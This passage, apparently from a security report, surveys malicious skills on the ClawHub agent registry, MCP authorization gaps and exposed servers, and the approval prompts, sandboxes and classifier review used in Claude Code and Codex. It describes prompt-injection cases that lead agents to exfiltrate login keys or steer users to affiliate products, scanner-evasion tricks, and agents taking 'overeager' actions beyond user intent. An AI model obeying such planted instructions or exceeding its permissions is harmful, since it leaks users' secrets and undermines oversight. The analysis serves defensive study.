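Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills. ClawHub had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12 percent to under 8 percent. The new finds included fake security scanners.

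Other figures from the same months vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, or roughly 20 percent of the registry. The number agrees with Koi's, but it would be 20 percent only if the registry held about 4,000 skills. The most likely explanation is that someone divided a later count by an earlier registry size. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills, while Snyk, another security company, counted only 76 among the 3,984 skills it examined.

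The *Technical Report* (2026) on Snyk's scan says the researchers confirmed each of the 76 by hand and did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged, which partly explains the low count. But the report counts copies of the same skill separately, which raises the number because attackers often republish one skill under many names.

Researchers who looked beyond ClawHub found much lower rates. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January from two registries that index skills stored on GitHub. They searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, then ran each of the 4,287 matches in a container stocked with fake passwords. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and after reviewing them by hand the researchers judged 157 to be malicious. One attacker imitating well-known brands was behind more than half of the 157.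 The method is strict and could miss an attack that waits longer than the 60-second time limit. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a wider search of seven registries, in which reviewers confirmed 400 of 620 flagged skills, 262 of them in three registries that already had security checks.

| Source | Date (2026) | Where | Malicious | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | Two GitHub indexes | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
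| Koi | Early February | ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | ClawHub | 824 | over 10,700 | under 7.7% |
| *Technical Report* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | By March | Seven registries | 400 | about 150,000 | 0.3% |
| OpenClaw | June | ClawHub | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

ClawHub had an unusually high rate of malicious skills in February because one campaign had concentrated on it. By June, after removals and substantial growth, its rate was close to what researchers had found elsewhere. These figures don't account for how many people installed each skill. An attacker who uploads a hundred copies of one skill adds a hundred to the count but may not reach many more victims than with a single copy.

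### The 26 percent figure

The earlier survey by Liu and colleagues reports a much larger figure, 26.1 percent, but that figure measures something different. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from the same two GitHub indexes. After they removed duplicates, near-empty files and skills not in English, 31,132 remained.

Two automatic scanners searched for 14 patterns, such as code that reads secret keys, downloads a script from elsewhere or requests administrator rights. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each flagged skill in full and checked whether the concern was real. To test the system, two researchers independently labelled 200 skills by hand. Of the skills the system flagged, 86.7 percent had a problem, and the system found 82.5 percent of the skills the researchers had marked as having one. After allowing for these errors, Liu and colleagues estimated that between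 23 and 30 percent of skills had a problem.

About half of the flagged skills (12.8 percent of the total) had only low-severity problems. Typically, they didn't specify which version of another package they needed, so a later, malicious version could be installed. Another 8.1 percent of the total were ambiguous, and the remaining 5.2 percent had patterns that the researchers said strongly suggested malicious intent.

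Even 5.2 percent probably far overstates the share of malicious skills. A month later, the stricter study of the same two registries confirmed only 0.16 percent as malicious. Legitimate tools also read secret keys to log in to other services, and a security-testing skill looks dangerous by design. The December team examined its 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23. Some of the gap may also come from attacks that the January tests could not trigger.

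A careless skill can still harm the person who installs it, but its author should get a warning rather than the ban that malware calls for. A registry that doesn't distinguish between the two will punish many honest publishers.

### What ClawHub changed

At first, anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub from a GitHub account at least a week old, and ClawHub hid a skill after more than three users reported it. A later user's guide hosted on ClawHub quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum account age, so the wait seems to have doubled. An attacker can get around the wait by creating accounts in advance. Limiting how many skills an account can publish might do more, because Guo and colleagues traced 81 percent of the 703 malicious skills they collected to two accounts. OpenClaw has since added bulk publishing to its list of forbidden behaviour.

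OpenClaw added VirusTotal scanning to ClawHub within about a week of Koi's report. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) covered the change on 9 February. ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and checked the archive's fingerprint against VirusTotal's records. If there was no match, it uploaded the archive, and a language model summarised what the skill would do. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned skills daily in case a clean one became malicious. OpenClaw admitted at the launch that a harmful instruction in natural language would not trigger a virus signature.

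OpenClaw also added checks to its own software. Before installing the other programs a skill depends on, the gateway runs a scanner for dangerous code, and OpenClaw says that critical findings block the installation by default. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41377* describes a weaker check for plugins, which are installed separately. In versions before 2026.3.31, if the scan itself failed, OpenClaw gave a warning but continued the installation, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default.

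In May, OpenClaw described a system that gave each plugin version its own verdict. ClawHub could hold or quarantine one release without restricting the plugin's other releases, and the install command blocked any release that ClawHub had marked as malicious and quarantined. Users could still install plugins from GitHub or from a file someone had sent them.

Some malicious skills still got through. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that were available on ClawHub. Two used the earlier method, a fake prerequisite on a text-sharing site, to deliver a different Mac password stealer, and one of these had passed ClawHub's audit. Another began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of padding to evade the many scanners that skip very large files. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

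The other two contained nothing that a virus scanner would recognise. The publisher of one, money-radar, presented it as a financial adviser. It had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to buy a new token after the operator had bought some at the lowest price.

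### The NVIDIA collaboration

On 1 June OpenClaw announced a collaboration with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each skill now comes with a Skill Card, a summary of who published it, what it can do and what the checks found. ClawHub writes the card from its own checks instead of relying on the publisher's description. NVIDIA also supplied a scanner called SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for behaviour that doesn't match a skill's stated purpose. Its findings are advisory. An AI agent weighs them with VirusTotal's results and a scan of the code, then gives a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

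OpenClaw published scan results for 67,453 skill versions. SkillSpector flagged 48.7 percent of them, VirusTotal 7.75 percent and the code scan 6.6 percent. Only one of the three scanners flagged 82 percent of the flagged skills. The final judge classified 206 versions as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, although the comparison is a little circular because the judge had received both scanners' results.

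OpenClaw interprets this as evidence that each scanner detects a different kind of risk and that a judge has to combine their results. That is plausible, but the final judge also labelled 25,504 versions suspicious. That is 38 percent of the catalogue, too many for the warning to help users much in deciding which skills to avoid.

In February, ClawHub published new releases first and scanned them afterwards. By 25 November, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, it kept a new release out of search and blocked its installation until the checks had passed. It did not publish the release if the checks found malicious content, kept failing or timed out. Publishers also could not label their own skills "verified" or "official".

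In September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal alongside SkillSpector and a scanner from Tencent, but by late November OpenClaw had removed VirusTotal from the list. If ClawHub has also stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner that agreed most often with the malicious verdicts in June.

### The cost in false alarms

Checks at this scale also flag innocent publishers. In one month in spring 2026, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. Around 460 of them, roughly two thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills ClawHub had wrongly labeled "suspicious". The figure does not show how many authors gave up without appealing. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, if ClawHub blocks a release, its author can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version.

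Some appeals are hard to judge. In March the publisher iret77 complained about the label on a skill called clawsy, arguing that the current version contained no executable code because all the scripts had moved to GitHub. But the skill's instructions told users to download an installation script from GitHub and run it immediately. There is no sign that the script was harmful, but ClawHavoc's Mac victims received the same kind of instruction. Moving the code out made the package look cleaner to a scanner but left users with less protection, because a publisher can change a script on GitHub after ClawHub has approved the skill.

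### How npm tightened its rules

npm also let anyone register a name and publish under it. JavaScript projects commonly depend on hundreds of packages, most of which the developer has never heard of, so one bad release can travel a long way.

In 2018 the package event-stream had well over a million downloads a week, but its maintainer had lost interest in it and gave control to a volunteer who offered to help. The volunteer added a new dependency, which soon contained encrypted code that ran only inside a bitcoin wallet called Copay, where it stole the keys to large balances. No one noticed for weeks. Stronger passwords would not have prevented this, because the maintainer had given the attacker the right to publish.

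Most of npm's later rules deal with stolen accounts. After attackers hijacked several popular packages in 2021, GitHub, which had bought npm in 2020, made two-factor login compulsory in stages. Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents (other packages that rely on them) had to use it from February 2022. By November, the rule covered maintainers of every package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

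In September 2025, one maintainer typed his password and login code into a fake npm page, and attackers used them to publish malicious versions of some of the most downloaded packages on the registry. About a week later came Shai-Hulud, a worm, or self-spreading program. It ran from an install script, which is code that a package can run as soon as someone installs it. The script searched the developer's machine for passwords and access tokens and posted them publicly on GitHub. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of that developer's packages. The worm reached more than 500 packages, and a second version in November infected hundreds more.

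Two changes address this kind of attack. With trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, a developer names the repository and automated workflow that may release a package. When the workflow runs, npm verifies its identity and issues a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token for a worm to steal. GitHub also shortened the life of ordinary tokens and cancelled the oldest type in December 2025.

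The other change affects install scripts. pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and developers now approve the few packages that need them. Bun, another alternative, has a similar rule with a built-in list of exceptions. npm's own program still ran the scripts by default at the end of 2025.

npm took twelve years to require two-factor login even for its most important packages. ClawHub was checking skills before publication within months of opening. It had learned from older registries, but it had also come under attack almost immediately, and in public.

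### Which npm measures work for skills

Account protections for publishers work as well for skills as for code, because an attacker can use a stolen token to publish either. ClawHub has adopted only some of these protections. In November 2026 it offered trusted publishing for plugin packages, but its standard workflow for publishing skills from a repository still relied on a stored token. Stronger account protection would have done little against ClawHavoc, since those attackers seem to have published new skills under their own accounts. It will matter more once some skills have large followings and their publishers' accounts become worth hijacking.

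Holding new releases until someone has checked them and letting users stay on one fixed version also carry over. But when a skill sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, as money-radar did, the page can change while the skill stays the same, and neither measure covers that change. Code packages can download things too, but an agent will follow instructions written in ordinary text.

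Scanning transfers less well. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and run to confirm that the attack worked. The best specialised tool caught 98.4 percent of attacks written as code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. VirusTotal ranked near the top on real malicious skills and near the bottom on the full set. It caught the real ones easily because 86 percent used the same fake-prerequisite trick. Tools borrowed from package security and from prompt-injection defence did poorly, and one flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

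In the researchers' test skills, written attacks worked less often than code attacks (75.8 percent versus 94.5 percent). A script does the same thing every time, whereas a model sometimes fails to follow a hostile instruction or misinterprets it.

Turning off install scripts barely helps with skills, though it works for npm, where the script is a separate part that most packages can do without. In the December survey, 88.5 percent of skills had only instructions and no scripts, and an agent has to read the instructions to use the skill. The nearest equivalent is to restrict what the agent may do while it follows the instructions.

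Liu and colleagues recommend that each skill declare the permissions it needs and that the framework enforce the list while the skill runs. A weather skill could then look up a forecast but not open a file of secret keys, whatever its instructions said. npm has no such system, but browsers have one for extensions. An early study found that about a quarter of browser extensions asked for dangerous permissions.

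## The Model Context Protocol and authorization added after adoption

A skill gives an agent instructions for a task, but the agent still needs to connect to the services the task uses, such as a calendar or database. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common format for discovering and calling tools. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools adopted it, and that Anthropic donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main official libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The first version had no rules for checking who was calling a tool.

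### Where one tool call needs an identity check

The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or an agent framework. It contains a client that exchanges messages with a server, the program that offers the tools.

Suppose the user with the plumber's invoice keeps her accounts with an online bookkeeping service that runs an MCP server. Her client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, and the host adds these to the model's input. When she asks what she paid the plumber last year, the model outputs a request to use the tool "search_invoices" with "plumber" as the input. The client sends the request to the server as a short structured message, the server runs the search, and the host gives the result to the model.

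The message contains the tool's name and inputs. It can also contain the client's name and version, but the client fills these in itself and any other program could copy them. None of this proves whose invoices the server should open. The server has to establish that before it runs the search, and preferably before it lists its tools, since the list shows a stranger what the server can do.

For servers on a network, MCP handles authorization with OAuth, an established standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing her password. The server refuses a request that comes without an access token and tells the client where to get one. The client opens the user's browser, she logs in and approves the access, and the client receives a token that it must attach to every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the bookkeeping server to check that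 the token is valid and was issued for that server. If the token allows only reading and the call would change a record, the server should refuse and name the missing permission.

The host starts a local server as a process on the same computer and communicates with it through the process's standard input and output, or "stdio". Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs with the user's identity and that remote machines cannot reach it. There is therefore no remote caller to authenticate, and the important decision is whether the host should start the program at all.

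None of this stops prompt injection, because a call that a poisoned email prompts carries the same valid token as one the user wanted.

### Five versions of the specification

The MCP specification uses capitalized keywords to show how binding each rule is. MUST means a rule is required, SHOULD means it is strongly recommended, and MAY means it is optional.

The launch specification of November 2024 described authentication and authorization as "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though the designers were considering ways to add them. Clients and servers could agree on their own method. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues link this gap to MCP's origins as a tool for local connections.

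The next version, released four months later, added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, which Model Context Protocol (2025) lists as the first major change. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made the framework as a whole optional. Network servers SHOULD follow it, while stdio servers SHOULD NOT and should instead take any credentials they need from their local environment. Its MUST requirements apply only to implementations that choose to use the framework, and this has stayed true in every version since.

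| Version | Required of those using the framework | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework | Any method the two sides agree on |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for the service that issues tokens | Using the framework at all; automatic registration of new clients |
| June 2025 | Clients name the server a token is for; servers reject tokens meant for others | Using the framework at all |
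| November 2025 | The June checks remain | Using the framework at all; a new preferred way to register clients |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer's name if the response includes it; clients keep each issuer's credentials separate | Using the framework at all; issuers including their name |

A network server with no login at all still departs only from a recommendation, but this arrangement is easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, and SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version mandates it.

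To address token theft, the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to say which server each token is for, according to its changelog. Suppose the user also connects a recipe server that turns out to be malicious. If the token her client sends there also works at the bookkeeping service, the recipe server's owner can use it to read her accounts.

Client registration was harder to settle. OAuth services usually know in advance which programs will request access, but an MCP client may connect to a server whose operator has never heard of it. The March 2025 version recommended that clients register automatically on first contact. In November 2025 the maintainers began to prefer identifying each client by a web address where its developer publishes its details. They deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, though it will keep working for at least a year. The November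 version also lets a client request permissions step by step instead of all at the start.

The July 2026 version also addressed an attack that tricks a client using several token issuers into sending one issuer's login code to another. The client must now compare the issuer's name with the one it expected. But according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), including the name is only recommended (SHOULD), and the client proceeds if an issuer neither advertises nor sends it. The maintainers expect to require the name later.

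The same release removed sessions, in which a server gave each client a number at the start and used it to recognise the client afterwards. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. The internet company Akamai has warned that attackers could tamper with information the client now holds to reach other people's data, according to SC Media. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. That is partly true, but a session number never proved who the caller was, so a secure server already needed a separate check.

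*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the specification's versions as of mid-November, when July's was still the latest. Dhamsania warns that servers from the first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

### What scans of public servers found

In 2025 the security company Knostic used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and its own tools to find 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that Knostic's staff checked 119 of them by hand and that all 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication. The check did not establish whether a stranger could also use the tools, and Goldberg does not explain how the team picked the 119.

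Zhou and colleagues ran a larger and more careful scan, collecting 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and the similar search engine FOFA. They sent each address an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools with no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed token or key, and 30.45 percent used OAuth.

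The researchers then looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. The 40 percent figure therefore includes servers that expose no private data, and some of these, such as a server that only gives out weather forecasts, may not need a login.

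Padilla's figure from July 2026 is much higher, with 91.8 percent of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth, but it includes any servers protected by only a fixed key. Counted the same way, the figure in Zhou and colleagues' data would be about 70 percent. The samples also differ, because Padilla drew on package registries and MCP directories as well as search engines. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments.

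Censys's *MCP Servers on the Internet* records which version of the specification servers reported, but not what share of them had no login. On 28 April 2026, 89.4 percent of 12,520 services reported the March 2025 version, and under 2 percent reported either of the two newer ones. Client and server negotiate the version when they connect, so the result may partly reflect the version Censys's scanner requested. If the result is even roughly right, most operators were a year behind on the token rules, whether or not they used them. About 90 servers advertised tools with names like "run_command", but Censys did not try to run them.

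As with exposed OpenClaw gateways, these scans miss every server on a private network or a personal computer.

### The Inspector gets a session token

MCP Inspector is the project's own tool for testing servers. Developers use it through a web page that sends instructions to a helper program on the same computer. The helper can run a command to start a local MCP server.

Until June 2025 the helper accepted instructions without authentication. A malicious website open in a developer's browser could send it requests that included commands to run, and this flaw, CVE-2025-49596, let a stranger take over the developer's computer. The lack of authentication probably seemed harmless because developers ran the tool on their own machines, but a local address gave no protection, as with OpenClaw's control page.

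The maintainers changed the default so that the helper now creates a random session token each time it starts and rejects requests without it. The helper also checks which website a request came from. Developers can turn authentication off, but the setting's name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". Few have a reason to turn it off, because the Inspector opens its page with the token already filled in.

This fix was unusually easy because the same team wrote the web page and the helper, so it could pass a secret between them without asking the developer to do anything. The maintainers don't have that control over MCP servers in general, which thousands of other people write and run.

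### Who should supply the default

According to the launch specification, MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles "at the protocol level", so developers SHOULD build consent, access controls and privacy protections into their own applications. Later versions repeat this. The position is reasonable because one protocol has to serve both public weather data and private mailboxes, a local process does not need OAuth, and a written standard cannot make anyone follow it.

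Critics reply that developers in a hurry leave out whatever is optional. Bitsight makes this argument in *It's 2 AM*, after its researchers found servers that would describe their tools and data to anyone who connected. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization controls. Dhamsania goes further and writes that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are. That was true of the first version, but MCP has had an authorization framework since March 2025.

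The scans support the critics' claim that many developers left authentication out, but they cannot show how many would have included it if the specification had required it. Requiring OAuth would not have been enough by itself, either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in each server. Of these servers, 96.6 percent had problems with automatic registration, the method the specification had recommended in March 2025. The researchers could test only servers that supported this method, so the result may not hold for others.

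Anderson's account of platforms competing for developers fits the history fairly well. The maintainers wrote in July 2026 that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. A compulsory login in 2024 would have made servers slower to build when MCP depended on developers building them. MCP's local origins adequately explain why the first version did not require authorization, but they explain less well why the maintainers wrote rules for network servers by March 2025 and still made them optional.

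The official libraries could offer a compromise between the two positions by requiring authentication for any server open to the network unless the developer explicitly turned it off. Someone publishing weather forecasts would have to write one more line of code to allow access without authentication, and a developer who had never read the specification would get a protected server.

Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both favour another approach, in which an organisation puts a gateway in front of all its MCP servers to check identity and permissions in one place. This suits a company with a security team but doesn't help someone who connects a server at home.

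### The dispute over local servers

In January 2026 the debate turned to stdio, the transport used for local servers. The host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* criticises Anthropic's libraries for passing on these commands without checking them. An attacker who can change the configuration, for example through a malicious package or a web form that accepts server settings, can choose what the computer runs.

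OX ran commands on six live production platforms this way, and its work led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE* names LangChain, LiteLLM and the code editor Cursor among the affected projects. The figure of 200,000 servers in OX's title is an estimate, and according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable.

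OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January. Anthropic replied that this was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". It declined to change the protocol and said cleaning up untrusted input was the developer's job. LangChain gave a similar answer, and the makers of FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers, said they did not consider it a vulnerability.

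Anthropic's reply makes sense for the intended use of stdio, in which a user writes her own configuration file. She can already run any command she likes, and a local process is safer than a server listening on the network. The reply makes less sense for a website that lets customers add MCP servers through a form, because the command then runs on the website's computers. Such a site should not pass customers' text to a command line, as Anthropic says, but several development teams made this mistake with the same library, much as OpenClaw's developers repeated one faulty sender check across many chat apps. A warning or restriction in the library would have reached all of those teams.

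A restriction would not be simple to design. Many local servers start through npx, a program that downloads and runs npm packages, so a list of approved commands that included npx would allow almost anything on npm. Checking the package's source wouldn't be enough either, since MCPProxy (2026) reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a poisoned test submission.

Anthropic updated its guidance to advise caution with stdio, but the OX researchers considered the update ineffective. The November 2025 version of the specification had already gone a little further by advising clients to get the user's explicit consent before they install or run a local server, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). This would stop a silent change to the configuration if the client follows the advice and the user can tell from a line of text whether the command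 is safe.

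## Approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents can ask their users to approve actions dozens of times a day. Claude Code and Codex run commands on a programmer's computer, and their makers use three methods to control those commands. The agent can ask the user before it acts, a sandbox can restrict what its commands can access, or a second model can review actions in the user's place.

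Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the notes in a downloaded package, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to upload the developer's login keys to an outside address. The agent then prepares the upload command.

### Asking the user every time

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can still choose this setting, now called Manual mode.

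The developer would see the upload command before it ran, and would refuse it if she read the prompt. She can also notice problems that no rule covers, such as a command that would change the database her customers are using. Approval prompts fail when she approves without reading or can't tell from the text what the command will do.

Approval prompts also fail to protect users who have told the agent to stop asking. Claude Code lets users save allow rules, which approve a type of command in advance. A rule for one test program is fairly safe, but a rule that allows any Python program is almost as broad as one that allows every command.

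### How prompts lose their force

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to usage data reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic adds that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August, users were accepting 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 995 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5 percent of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because users can reject a harmless plan when they'd prefer a different approach.

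In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

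The testers were not working on their own projects, so people may well be more careful at home. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace prompts with automatic review. But real users would have to catch dangerous commands at almost four times the testers' rate to stop even half of them. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Part of that decline could come from selection, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

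People also turn prompts off more often as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 percent by around 750 sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). The data covered all interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

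Anthropic interprets the rise as trust building gradually, but says some of it may just be people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, who may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had saved an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules let any Python or Node program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

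OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks. OpenClaw, whose own prompts are off by default, describes users switching on "YOLO mode" after a few minutes so that work can continue, but gives no count.

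Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell or build agents. An exception is CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), which reports a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent said they still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true share could be higher.

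### Confining commands in a sandbox

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits on each command and any program it starts. Codex uses macOS's built-in Seatbelt feature and, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap. It also has a sandbox for Windows.

By default, commands in Codex's sandbox can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. The upload in the example would therefore fail unless someone approved it. Even inside the project, Codex keeps a few folders read-only, including the one that holds the version history, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

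Claude Code's sandbox also lets commands write only to the project folder, but by default they can read most of the computer. A proxy outside the sandbox lets them connect only to approved domains. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, an agent needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read. One that can write anywhere could alter the system to give itself network access.

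An agent in a sandbox can still take unwise actions with the access it has, such as deleting the project it is working on or writing bad code that causes harm once the developer releases it. If the developer allows access to a large site such as GitHub, the agent may be able to send data there. Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands and relies on permission rules to control its file-editing tools.

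The main benefit of sandboxing for the user is fewer interruptions, because commands that stay inside the sandbox don't need approval. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Both figures reflect use by the companies' own staff, who presumably know better than most people how to set up a sandbox.

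Claude Code's sandbox needs extra packages on Linux, and Docker does not run inside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, which lets people keep working but is not fail-safe. An administrator can set it to stop instead.

The same tools can confine other programs, such as local MCP servers, which would then no longer have all of their user's permissions. Anthropic has published its sandbox as a separate package that can run a local MCP server, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an MCP server as an example of a program that Codex's sandbox can confine. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototypes that work with several coding agents and run every command in a separate Linux environment, with access only to the folders and hosts the user has allowed.

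### Letting a second model review

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise between constant prompts and no prompts. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows most file reads and project edits, since the developer can inspect edits afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.

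The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so these can't directly influence its decision. A quick first stage blocks any doubtful action, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked actions. A separate scan checks incoming content for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

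In the example, the classifier would receive a request to fix a test and a command to send login keys to an unknown address, and it should block the command. The agent then receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the classifier blocks by default, including sending sensitive data outside, running code straight from a download, mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live systems. The classifier allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists. The original block list also included pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but by November the default rules generally allowed this. Anthropic can therefore change the classifier's rules for everyone who hasn't customised them.

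Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only requests to leave the sandbox and other actions that would already need approval. The reviewer is another Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives the results of earlier tool calls and can look up missing context, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more information but also exposes it to text that an outsider may have written.

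A wrong approval can do similar damage in Claude Code and Codex, because Codex runs an approved command with the extra access requested. But fewer actions depend on the reviewer's judgment in Codex, only 7.2 percent in OpenAI's sample. Without a sandbox, Claude Code relies on that judgment for almost every shell command that could change something.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee safety. Their testers found that it sometimes approved commands it should have refused. It also isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do damage inside the sandbox.

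### The current defaults

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. By late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. The table shows Claude Code's permission settings as of November, its sandbox setting as of May, and Codex's settings as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
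| Goes ahead without review | Most reading; edits in the project folder | Reading, edits and commands inside the project |
| Needs review | Most other commands and network requests | Edits outside the project; network access |
| Reviewer | A second model | The user |
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Network for commands | Reachable, subject to review | Off |
| Flag that removes the checks | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |

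When it runs from a script, Claude Code starts in Manual mode and refuses any action not approved in advance. Codex recommends read-only access in a folder without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo. By default, it answers web searches from a stored index instead of fetching live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions.

Codex users can switch to automatic review without changing the configuration file by using the `--approve-for-me` flag, added in August (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

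Codex's sandbox counts as a safe default. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to a list of prohibitions, because an action goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it. It does fail safe in one way, since Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no result.

Anthropic's bypass flag leaves a few prompts in place, such as one before a command that would delete the user's home folder. A later version added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes this prompt too. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment whose contents the user is willing to lose.

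### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested the first version of its classifier on three sets of actions:

- Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent.
- Of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 percent.
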